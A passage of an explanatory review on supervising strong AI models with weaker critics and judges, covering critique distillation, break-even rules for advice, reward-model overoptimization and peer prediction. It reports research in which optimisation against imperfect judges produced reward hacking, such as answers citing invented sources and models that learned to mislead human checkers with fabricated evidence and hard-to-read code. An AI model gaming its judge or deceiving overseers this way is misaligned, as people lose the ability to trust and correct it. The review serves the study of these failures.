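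However, Qwen2.5-72B was far stronger than the critic, so the signal didn't come entirely from a weak supervisor. Yu and colleagues also tried letting a critic's own base model compare the revisions, and this worked about as well for Llama-3-8B. That is promising, but the weak model then has to judge which of two answers is better, so the critic still depends on scoring.

Other small critics have helped larger models. In *RefCritic* (2025), a trained 14-billion-parameter critic raised the accuracy of QwQ, a stronger reasoning model, by 1.5 points over a majority vote on the 2025 AIME, a gain of less than one problem. *DeepCritic* (2025) reports that a trained 7-billion-parameter critic helped a 72-billion-parameter model correct its mathematics. It also warns that a rival critic of the same size had distorted the comparison by putting correct answers in its critiques. Such a critique is effectively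 a label, and a small model that can write one may be better at the task than the large model it critiques.

### Training the strong model to do without the critic

Advice during use costs extra time and computing power, so Jin and colleagues also trained the strong model to answer as if it had already read a helpful critique. They call the method *on-policy critique distillation*. "On-policy" means that the model learns from its own current answers, and "distillation" means that one model learns to imitate another's predictions. Here, both are versions of the same model. Each round has five steps:

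1. The strong model writes eight answers to each question.
2. The weak model criticises each answer.
3. The strong model revises each answer using its critique.
4. A filter keeps a critique only if the revised answer is correct and the critique is relevant and useful as guidance.
5. The strong model trains on the answers whose critiques passed the filter, along with those kept from earlier rounds.

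In the last step, a frozen copy of the strong model acts as the teacher. The teacher receives the question and the critique, while the student receives only the question. At each point in the original answer, both give probabilities for what should come next, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The revised answer is used only to test the critique, and the student never trains on it directly.

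The loss measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. If p is the student's probability for a possible next word and q is the teacher's, the loss at that point is the sum over possible words of

p × log(p / q)

and training minimises its total along the answer, averaged over answers. Take the problem of counting the numbers divisible by 3 or 5. After "333 + 200", suppose the student gives a 90% chance to stopping at 533 and 10% to subtracting the overlap. The teacher has read "check whether the two groups overlap" and gives 40% and 60%. The loss is 0.9 × log(0.9 / 0.4) + 0.1 × log(0.1 / 0.6), or about 0.55. If the student moves to 60% and 40%, the loss falls to 0.08. The student has become more likely to subtract the overlap without being told to check for it.

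Phi-4's average accuracy on IFEval rose from 61.6% to 68.7% over two passes through 2,500 training instructions. The science experiment used smaller models. It trained Qwen3-4B-Base, with critiques from Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on 129 GPQA questions outside the Diamond set. On 121 other questions, accuracy rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7% in the sixth round, then fell to 39.3% by the tenth. That is a gain of about five questions at the peak and about one by the end. The peak probably overstates the improvement, because the researchers identified it from the same questions they used to measure the gain. The loss, which training is meant to reduce, rose from 4 to 16. Jin and colleagues suggest that weak critiques are a noisier guide in science, where an answer depends on several precise steps.

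The filter is a bigger problem for their claim, because the developer needs ground truth for every training question to know whether a revised answer is correct. Jin and colleagues motivate the method with cases where reliable labels are unavailable, but the filter wouldn't work there. The experiment therefore shows that a weak model's critiques can be useful once someone with the right answers has removed many of the bad ones.

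A developer who has the right answers also has simpler options. Before training, the science model got at least one of eight answers right on 70% of the test questions. If it did about as well on the training questions, the same check could have found correct answers to most of them without a critic, and the model could have trained on those. The main results don't include this comparison or one with a strong model trained on the weak model's labels. The second comparison matters because strong models often outperform the weak models that label their training data. The results show improvement over an untrained model, but they don't test whether critiquing is a better use of a weak model than labelling or scoring.

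### When advice does more good than harm

Whether advice helps depends on how often the strong model was right to begin with. Let s be the share of its first answers that are right. Suppose that critiques lead it to repair a share a of its wrong answers and to spoil a share b of its right ones. Its accuracy then changes by

(1 − s) × a − s × b

so critiques help only if

b / a < (1 − s) / s

If a critic's advice repairs 20% of wrong answers and spoils 10% of right ones, the effects on 100 answers are:

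| Accuracy before revision (s) | Repaired | Spoiled | Net change | b / a must be below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 5 | +5 | 1.00 |
| 70% | 6 | 7 | −1 | 0.43 |
| 90% | 2 | 9 | −7 | 0.11 |
| 95% | 1 | 9.5 | −8.5 | 0.05 |

If the strong model is already right 95% of the time, the critic must fix wrong answers at 19 times the rate at which it spoils right ones to keep accuracy from falling. The strong models in Jin and colleagues' experiments were right between 38% and 72% of the time before any help, which made the test fairly lenient. A critic that improved their answers could still make a more accurate model's answers worse.

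The rule compares revising an answer using a critique with leaving it unrevised. Using the critic is justified only if its critiques also lead to better results than revision without a critique, which has its own rates of repairing wrong answers and damaging right ones.

*The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) states the same rule in terms of failure rates and tests it on agents, AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps. The critic, a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, predicted whether an agent was about to fail instead of writing critiques. Given one failing and one successful run, it rated the failing one as riskier about 94% of the time. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last step or added a warning.

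The warnings often lowered the agents' success rates. On factual questions that take several steps to answer, three agents succeeded 57% to 70% of the time on their own. Even the best version of the intervention left one agent's success rate unchanged, lowered another's by 2.3 percentage points and lowered the third's by 25.5. On simulated household tasks, where the agents succeeded less than 17% of the time, the best version raised success rates by 0.5 to 2.8 points.

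In a pilot on 50 of the household tasks, Qwen3-8B succeeded 10.7% of the time without help. The interventions turned about 12% of its failures into successes and about 56% of its successes into failures. Because failures were eight times as common as successes, the net effect was a gain of 0.893 × 12 − 0.107 × 56, or about 4.7 percentage points. The same interventions would have sharply lowered the success rate of an agent that usually succeeds.

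The three agents reacted very differently to the same critic, so a and b depend on the model receiving the advice as well as the one giving it. Vasudev and colleagues found that even perfect predictions of failure would have raised success by only 4 to 8 points. They recommend measuring both rates on about 50 tasks before using a critic, which requires someone who can tell which tasks succeeded.

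The rule also shows how often the strong model must reject bad critiques. Suppose a critic objects to 80% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, and the strong model corrects half of the wrong answers that the critic objects to, so a is 40%. If the strong model starts at 70% accuracy, critiques help even if it changes every right answer that the critic objects to. If it starts at 95%, critiques help only if it keeps at least 79% of those right answers.

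### Do strong models resist bad advice?

In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, Tanveer (2026) gave Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 100 olympiad problems, and it solved 52. Three reviewers then each checked all 100 solutions. If a reviewer objected to a solution, Gemini revised it once, and Tanveer counted what happened after each objection.

| Reviewer | Wrong answers it objected to (of 48) | Repaired | Right answers it objected to (of 52) | Spoiled | Final score |
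|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite itself | 41 | 9 | 18 | 3 | 58 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 27 | 12 | 1 | 0 | 64 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 52 |

When Gemini reviewed its own answers, it kept 15 of the 18 right answers it had wrongly criticised. Tanveer attributes this to inertia and points out that the final score would have fallen below 52 if Gemini had changed its answer every time. But Gemini changed 32 of the 41 wrong answers it had criticised (78%) and only 3 of the 18 right ones (17%). It may have solved each problem again and reached the same result more reliably when the result was right. The difference gives some support to the idea that a strong model can use its own knowledge to sort good advice from bad. Identifying a wrong answer wasn't enough to correct it, since only 9 of the 32 changes produced the right answer.

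Llama-3.1-8B could solve almost none of the problems, and its reviews changed nothing. This counts against the claim that a critic doesn't need to be able to do the task, although Llama's behaviour depended on how Tanveer worded and shortened the prompt. The most useful reviewer, gpt-oss-20B, was a mid-tier model that may not have been weaker than Gemini. The experiment is only a pilot, since it used one answering model and 100 problems.

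Other models abandon right answers more easily. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) tested a chemistry model at three stages of training by telling it that its answer was wrong, whether or not it was. The model abandoned 22% to 32% of its right answers and repaired only about 6% of its wrong ones. By the break-even rule, such feedback helps only a model that is right less than about a fifth of the time, and this model was right 28% to 41% of the time. The researchers compared the feedback with a neutral request to review the answer, so the loss wasn't just an effect of revising. Telling the model it was wrong lowered its accuracy by about 3 points at the first stage and 9 at the third.

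Bad advice is more persuasive when it comes with reasons. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) showed GPT-4o other models' wrong answers to questions it had answered correctly. GPT-4o switched to the wrong answer 64% of the time when it saw no reasoning, 78% when the answer came with invalid reasoning, and 87% when the reasoning was wrong but specific to the question. These rates are higher than usual because the researchers picked questions on which GPT-4o was easy to sway, but the differences between them are still informative. A weak critic may do less harm with a vague suggestion, such as "check the boundary cases", than with a detailed explanation of a fault that isn't there.

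Persuasion can correct a model's answer or make it wrong. The same paper examined 487 cases in which a model kept its answer when simply asked to reconsider and when shown the others' answers, but changed it after reading their reasoning. In 30% of these cases a wrong answer became right, in 34% a right answer became wrong, and in the rest one wrong answer replaced another.

The source and number of critics also affect whether a model abandons a right answer. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) reports that models do so most often when no other model agrees with them. A strong model is always in that position when its only adviser objects. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) gave judges tools to check an agent's work, then added one false note attributed to an authority. The note overturned up to 40% of the judges' correct verdicts, even though the judges had collected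 decisive evidence against it. Some judges verified the work and reached the right conclusion, then deferred to the note. A strong model might defer in the same way if a developer presents the weak critic as its supervisor.

A model that ignores all critiques avoids being misled by false ones but gains nothing from correct ones. *Feedback Friction* (2025) reports that models often fail to correct their answers even when the feedback comes from a model that has seen nearly complete correct solutions. *Precise but Uncoupled* (2026) compares two ways of organising several models working on mathematics problems. When one model was the designated reviewer, 88% of its objections were right, but useful critiques changed the next answer only 9% of the time. When the models discussed the problem as peers, 72% of objections were right, and useful ones changed the answer 74% of the time. The peer arrangement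 repaired more answers, so a developer who measured only the quality of the critiques would have chosen the less effective arrangement.

Training can make a model more selective. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ReCrit*, found that even Qwen3-max, a large model, fell from 51.2% to 48.8% on biology questions after feedback. They trained two smaller models with rewards that depend on the answers before and after feedback:

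| Before feedback | After feedback | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | +1 |
| Right | Right | +0.6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | −0.1 |
| Right | Wrong | −1 |

The reward is 1.6 lower for spoiling a right answer than for keeping it, and 1.1 higher for repairing a wrong answer than for leaving it. A model that maximises this reward will therefore change its answer only when it is clearly more likely to repair a wrong answer than to spoil a right one. The feedback could be critical, neutral or supportive, so the models couldn't do well by following its tone. In chemistry, biology and earth science, average accuracy after feedback rose from 38.2% to 51.5% for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 45.4% to 55.6% for the 9-billion-parameter model. Rewarding only the final answer did little to improve how the models responded to feedback.

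These rewards require ground truth, as Jin and colleagues' filter does. The feedback also came from templates with no information about the question, so the training taught the models to withstand pressure. That is easier than judging the specific and plausible objections that a weak critic will often make when it is wrong.

### Screening critiques without an answer key

A developer with no answer key could have a model check each critique before the strong model sees it. *Opera* (Mei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that write software. At intervals, and whenever the agent gets stuck or signals that it has finished, a critic model reviews its work and may propose one correction. A second call to the same model checks whether the evidence supports the diagnosis and whether the correction is necessary. This call can accept or reject the proposal but not rewrite it. A similar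 check decides when the problem has been solved.

The researchers measured how much these checks mattered by removing both of them. The agent was Qwen3.8-27B and the critic GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Benchmark | Success without a critic | Gain from unchecked critiques | Gain from checked critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 65.9% | 2.6 points | 7.9 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (100 tasks) | 75.3% | 3.0 points | 4.0 points |
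| DeepSWE | 32.4% | 4.5 points | 8.9 points |

Checking, which used no ground truth, roughly doubled the gain on DeepSWE and tripled it on Terminal-Bench. The difference on SWE-Bench Pro was too small to distinguish from the variation between runs.

Mei and colleagues also found that critiques helped stronger agents solve more of the tasks they had always failed, but made them fail more of the tasks they had always solved. Weaker agents rarely got worse, but they gained less on the tasks they had failed. The researchers suggest that stronger agents act on feedback more readily, whether or not it is right. If so, checking critiques becomes more important as the agent improves.

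The agent could also act as its own critic. On DeepSWE, this raised Qwen3.8-27B's score by 6.2 points, compared with 8.9 when GPT-5.6 Sol was the critic. Organised self-review therefore gave about two thirds of the benefit of a stronger critic, although it used more computing power than running the agent without any review.

The critic in these tests was either the agent itself or a leading commercial model, so the tests don't show whether a weak model could check its own critiques well enough to recognise the false ones. The small critics that made revision worse in Yu and colleagues' experiment did not check their critiques.

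## What happens when a strong model is trained on weak scores

A developer can use a judge's scores to choose among answers a model has already written, or as rewards to train the model. Training is riskier. A judge can do well on a fixed set of answers because the kinds of wrong answer it overrates are rare there, but training on its scores will make those answers more common.

### Choosing the best of many answers

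Suppose a strong model writes N answers to a question and a weak judge keeps the one it scores highest. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, prove a simple rule for how much this helps. Let r be the correlation between the judge's scores and the answers' true quality, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect judge. If scores and quality are jointly normally distributed (both follow a bell curve, and so does any mix of them), then on average

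gain from the weak judge = r × gain from a perfect judge

The proof measures quality and score in standard deviations from their averages. An answer's quality then equals r times its score, plus a remainder unrelated to the score. The remainder therefore averages zero among answers chosen by score.

For example, suppose a model's essays average 50 points with a standard deviation of 10. If a perfect judge picks the best of 16 essays, its pick would average about 68 points. If the judge's scores have a correlation of 0.5 with the true scores, its pick would average about 59. Extra attempts can make up for a weak judge, but this one would need about 31 essays to do as well as a perfect judge choosing from 4.

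By this rule, a weak judge wastes effort but never does harm, and more answers are always better. Real judges don't always follow it. In one of Reddy M and Karmakar's experiments, the answers were short arithmetic programs, and their quality was the share of test cases they passed. The weak judge scored programs by the instructions they contained, without running them. A random program passed about 8% of the cases. Given 2,048 programs, a perfect judge found one that passed 83% on average, but the weak judge's choice passed only 10%, which was worse than its choice from 512.

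The rule can also be too pessimistic. AI judges' scores for ordinary programming answers had a correlation of only about 0.12 with true quality, but when the judges chose from 32 answers, they achieved 74% of what a perfect judge would have. Selection depends on which answer the judge ranks first, and a correlation over all the answers is a poor guide to that.

### When training finds what the judge overrates

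Suppose 60% of a model's answers are right. The judge accepts 90% of the right answers and 30% of ordinary wrong ones. One answer in a hundred is wrong but cites an invented source, and the judge accepts every answer of this kind. This weakness hardly shows in a test, because it lowers the judge's balanced accuracy only from 80% to 79%.

Training usually rewards the model for accepted answers and penalises it for moving away from its original behaviour. If training finds the best trade-off between the two, it multiplies the original share of each kind of answer by

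e^(pressure × acceptance rate)

and then rescales the shares to add up to 100%. *Pressure* here means how much the reward counts compared with the penalty.

| Pressure | Right answers | Wrong, with an invented source | Other wrong answers | Accepted by the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 1% | 39% | 67% |
| 1 | 73% | 1% | 26% | 75% |
| 10 | 96% | 4% | 0.2% | 90% |
| 50 | 29% | 71% | 0% | 97% |
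| 100 | 0.3% | 99.7% | 0% | 100% |

This judge trains the model very well under moderate optimization pressure but ruins it under more, because an invented source earns slightly more reward than a right answer. The acceptance rate rises throughout, so a developer who watched only that rate would think the model was steadily improving.

An AI judge can overrate a model's answers even when the model isn't trying to deceive it. When Reddy M and Karmakar prompted a model to win over an AI judge, the model's scores didn't rise. But when they picked the most overrated answers from the model's honest attempts, the scores were far above the answers' true quality.

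The example also explains why accepting wrong answers tends to do more harm than rejecting right ones. Suppose the judge did not accept invented sources but always rejected brief right answers. Training would push the model towards longer answers that were still right. But if the judge reliably accepts some kind of wrong answer, training can push the model towards giving it. Judges also miss more of a stronger model's errors, so there may be more wrong answers of this kind as the model improves.

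This asymmetry applies to consistent mistakes. If the judge's mistakes are random, accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones count equally, as in balanced accuracy. Rejecting right answers can be just as harmful on a hard question if the judge rejects all of them, because any answer it accepts will be wrong.

### How true quality rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this rise and fall in language models. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained weaker judges, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences. They then optimised a GPT-3 model against each weaker judge and used the original reward model to measure the true quality of the GPT-3 model's answers.

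True quality first rose and then fell, while the weaker judge's scores kept rising. Two formulas fitted the results:

- choosing the best of N answers: quality = d × (α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: quality = d × (α − β log d)

Here d measures how far the answers have moved from the model's original ones. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. The constant α reflects the early gains, and β reflects how strongly the judge's errors reduce them. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, for example, selection works best at d = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing from about 1,400 answers. Gao and colleagues worked out the selection formula from experiments with up to 1,000 answers, then tested it successfully with up to 60,000.

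The judges must have made some errors that optimisation could exploit, because random noise in the scores can't explain the fall. If a score were true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, choosing higher scores would bring smaller gains than the scores suggest, but it would never make quality worse.

Larger judges and judges trained on more comparisons gave better results. Judges trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the study found no explicit law for the amount of data. Developers therefore can't use the study to calculate how many comparisons a judge needs.

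The size of the model being trained mattered less than one might expect. When a 12-million-parameter judge scored them, models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their best true quality at almost the same d, and the judge overrated both by about the same amount. This is mildly encouraging for weak supervision, but it compares only two sizes of an old family of models. Penalizing the model for moving away from the original had much the same effect as stopping training early. As with weak labels, finding the best stopping point requires ground truth.

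Reddy M and Karmakar found the same pattern more recently when they used a fixed, learned judge to train a model to write programs. The judge's scores rose while the reward measured by running the programs fell by 90%. When they kept updating the judge with the true results for 10% of the programs, the model ended with six times as much true reward. Limited ground truth may therefore be most useful for correcting the judge on the answers the model is currently writing.

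### More convincing to people, but no more correct

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on imperfect scores makes a model better at fooling people. On reading questions, the model chose one of two answers about a long story and argued for it. Its reward came from a judge trained either on human verdicts on such arguments or on people's preferences between chat replies. On programming problems, the model was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests, because people checking programs had tended to write only a few simple tests.

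The researchers then recruited 35 people to check answers to the reading questions, with three minutes for each, and 10 students to check programs, with ten minutes for each. The last two columns show the share of wrong answers they accepted.

| Task and source of reward | Change in overall approval | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judge trained on verdicts | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
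| Reading, judge trained on chat preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' actual accuracy hardly changed. On the reading questions, the trained model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. Its programs were harder to read, and even wrong ones could pass all the tests the students wrote. In one example, the trained model's program passed only 27% of the full set of tests, while the earlier model's passed 58%, yet the students found the earlier program easier to reject. When Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness instead, accuracy rose and the models' wrong answers misled people much less often.

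The reading results are weaker evidence than they seem. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) found that the training code cut the stories so short that about 87% of the questions couldn't be answered from what remained. The judge didn't see the story. The model had little chance of learning to be right, and the judge couldn't reward it for being right, so the model could raise its score mainly by arguing more persuasively.

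Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with chat preferences, this time giving the model and the judge the full text. They also used a newer model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they used the newer model but kept the original cuts, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the scores rose. They didn't repeat the tests with people or retrain the programming model, although they found that the code had also cut short about a third of the programming problems.

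The original researchers defend their design in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong. They say that such cuts are common in training, and that hiding the story from the judge imitates a person with no time to read it. Some weak supervisors do lack that time, but this doesn't justify hiding the story from the strong model. Together, the two studies suggest that weak scores are most likely to teach persuasion when the model can't find the right answer and the judge can't recognise it. The same kind of training can improve accuracy if the model can find right answers and the judge has some ability to recognise them.

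### Weak labels against weak scores

Developers often train a model first to imitate demonstrations, which are labels, and then to learn from preferences between answers, which are scores. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, made both signals unreliable by taking them from small models or people short of time. The tasks were mathematics, coding and following instructions safely.

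For the second stage they used *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains a model to make preferred answers more likely and rejected ones less likely, without a separate reward model. They compared it with another use of the same kind of preferences:

| Training | How it uses weak supervision | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | The strong model imitates the weak supervisor's answers | Still fairly effective |
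| Demonstrations, then DPO | The strong model then trains on the weak supervisor's preferences | No better than demonstrations only |
| Demonstrations, then label refinement | The preferences decide which demonstrations to replace with the strong model's own answers, and the strong model retrains on the corrected set | Better than DPO |

To propose replacements, the researchers split the demonstrations in half and trained a copy of the strong model on each half. Each copy then answered the questions from the other half, so it couldn't repeat a wrong demonstration it had memorised.

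Suppose 60% of the demonstrations are right, 70% of the strong model's proposed replacements are right, and the two are independent. Exactly one of them is then right on 46% of questions. If the weak judge picks the right one on 70% of those questions, 74% of the corrected set will be right. Tossing a coin would give 65%, and accepting every replacement would give 70%. The judge therefore improves on accepting every replacement only if it picks the right answer more than 61% of the time. Below that, any improvement over the original demonstrations comes from the strong model being better than they are.

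Ye and colleagues attribute DPO's failure to overoptimization. When preferences are unreliable, training needs a strong penalty on changes to the model to stop it from exploiting them, but the same penalty stops it from unlearning mistakes in the demonstrations. DPO can overoptimize even though it has no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that results from DPO and similar methods follow the same formula that Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning. In label refinement, a bad preference adds one bad example to the training set, and the model is trained to imitate the whole set rather than to maximize a score. A judge with a consistent bias could still fill the set with the same kinds of mistakes over many rounds.

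*Weak-to-strong Generalization via Formative Learning from Student Demonstrations & Teacher Evaluation* (2025) presents a more favourable view of training on weak scores. It argues that imitating weak labels makes the strong model behave more like the weak one, including its mistakes. In its method, EVE, the strong model writes its own answers and the weak model evaluates them, while a penalty keeps the strong model close to its original behaviour. The paper reports that EVE significantly outperforms existing weak-to-strong methods and is more robust to unreliable feedback than plain imitation and refinement methods.

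The two papers probably reach different conclusions partly because they start from different models. In Ye and colleagues' experiments, DPO kept the strong model close to a version that had already imitated weak demonstrations, while EVE keeps it close to its original version.

Suppose the weak supervisor's demonstrations contain a consistent mistake on a group of questions. The strong model originally answers 60% of these questions correctly, but only 40% after imitating the demonstrations. A judge accepts 80% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones. With a pressure of 2 in the earlier formula, training on the judge's scores raises the original model's accuracy to 73%, but raises the accuracy of the model that imitated the demonstrations to only 55%. More pressure could close the gap, but would also make it easier for the model to exploit the judge's errors.

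In both papers, the weak supervisor is more useful when it evaluates the strong model's answers than when it only provides its own answers for the strong model to copy. The papers disagree about whether those evaluations should reward the model or correct its training data. Settling that would require comparing the two methods using the same starting model and the same judge.

### Where weak scores have worked

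A judge can also be weak because people could supervise it only on easy problems. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (Sun and colleagues, 2024), reward models learned from human supervision to score solutions to mathematics problems at difficulty levels 1 to 3. They then scored solutions to problems at levels 4 and 5, without human supervision at those levels. They scored the steps of a solution as well as its result, which may help explain why the skill carried over, since a hard problem can contain many steps that could also appear in an easy one.

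On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, a 7-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning on these scores solved 34.0%. A 34-billion-parameter model solved 52.5% when a judge picked the best of 1,024 solutions. Current models do far better, but the result supports training judges on problems people can check and using them on problems people can't. It is weaker evidence about small or incompetent supervisors, because the supervision on the easy problems was good.

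Tao and Li (2025), in *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, tested a much smaller judge, OPT-125M, which has 125 million parameters. It learned from some of the human preferences in a large set of paired chat replies, then chose between the replies in the remaining pairs. Stronger models trained with DPO either on its choices or on the original human choices for the same pairs. A separate reward model then rated their replies:

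| Strong model's parameters | Trained on the weak model's choices | Trained on human choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 4.84 | 4.63 |
| 2.7 billion | 5.59 | 5.39 |
| 6.7 billion | 6.65 | 6.19 |
| 13 billion | 6.91 | 6.69 |

The judge's size made little difference. The smallest strong model scored 4.91 when trained on choices by Llama-3-8B and 4.52 when trained on choices by GPT-4, which had no special training for the task. GPT-4 also compared replies from models trained on a weak model's choices with replies from models trained on human choices, and each group won about half the time.

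These results look much better than the reward-modelling results of Burns and colleagues, where weak supervision recovered only about 10% of the performance gap. But Burns and colleagues measured how well a model predicted human preferences, while Tao and Li measured the quality of a model's replies. Human choices between chat replies are also an unreliable standard. OPT-125M chose the better reply in nearly half of the cases where it disagreed with a person. A model that learns from thousands of people's choices may average out some of their individual mistakes.

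Giving more weight in training to the choices a weak model is more confident in can help further. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), this produced a better model with 20% of the human annotations than standard DPO did with all of them.

Tao and Li's strong models, like those of Burns and colleagues, hadn't written the replies being scored, so they couldn't exploit the judge's weaknesses.

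### Rewarding answers that help predict other answers

A weak model may be able to supervise a stronger one without judging whether its answers are right. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use *peer prediction*, a method from economics for encouraging honest reports when nobody can check them. Several strong models answer the same question. A weak model, here called the predictor, estimates how likely one model's answer is, first without and then with another model's answer to read. The answer it reads earns

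log(probability after reading it) − log(probability before reading it)

and its total score adds up these rewards over the other models' answers.

Suppose the predictor gives another model's answer a 10% chance. If reading an honest answer raises this to 40%, that answer scores log 4, or about 1.39. If reading a misleading answer lowers it to 5%, that answer scores log 0.5, or about −0.69. The predictor doesn't need to identify the right answer. The method relies on true and informative answers being more useful for predicting what others will write. Someone who understands a tricky problem can often predict others' mistakes more easily than someone who doesn't understand it can predict an informed answer.

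Qiu and colleagues prove that, if all the models start with the same expectations, no model can raise its average reward by lying when the others are honest, and no other stable arrangement gives a higher average reward. In a large and varied group, the incentive to be honest still approximately holds even if the models' expectations differ. The proof doesn't cover models that coordinate their lies. It also covers only whether models report what they believe, and those beliefs can be wrong.

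To test the method in training, the researchers first taught Llama-3.1-8B to deceive, using 50,000 false answers. They then trained it with DPO on 120,000 pairs of answers, each with one high and one low peer prediction score. With a predictor of only 135 million parameters, Llama regained most of its lost accuracy. It did better than when it trained on ordinary scores from a judge with 135 million or 7 billion parameters. This shows that a very weak model can help restore honesty, but Llama was recovering abilities it already had. The pairs were also fixed in advance, so Llama couldn't learn to exploit the predictor during training.

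Peer prediction and ordinary judging responded very differently to the size gap. When strong models gave deliberately deceptive answers, ordinary judges did worse than chance if the answering model was 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked at more than 100 times. In another test, the researchers measured how closely each method's scores tracked whether answers were correct. The answers came from four models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters:

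| Size of the weak model | Correlation with correctness: peer prediction | Correlation with correctness: ordinary judge |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

These correlations are low partly because correctness is binary. But the crossover is clear, with peer prediction better for the three smallest models and ordinary judging better for the three largest.

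Qiu and colleagues compare the predictor to a juror. A capable juror can work out the case alone, so an informant's testimony changes little. A weak juror relies on the informant, so an honest report helps a lot and a false one does a lot of harm. The comparison explains why the method would lose its advantage as the predictor improves, but not why the correlation becomes negative, meaning the largest predictor tended to give right answers lower scores than wrong ones.

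A larger gap between the models doesn't always help either. When comparing honest and deceptive answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a 0.5-billion-parameter predictor scored the honest one higher 80% of the time, a 3-billion-parameter predictor 44% of the time, and a 7-billion-parameter predictor 74% of the time. Qiu and colleagues suggest trying several predictors on a small set of questions with known answers and keeping the best. Results also varied by subject. The correlation between average peer prediction scores and accuracy was 0.80 across mathematics topics, 0.02 for the humanities and −0.56 for general knowledge.

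The method is weakest when many of the answers are false in the same way. With four models answering and a 7-billion-parameter predictor, deception earned higher scores than honesty when at least two of the four were deceptive. A 360-million-parameter predictor did better, with mixed results only when three of the four were deceptive. Language models often make the same mistakes, which could cause the same problem even when the models are honest, because each one's wrong answer helps predict the others'.
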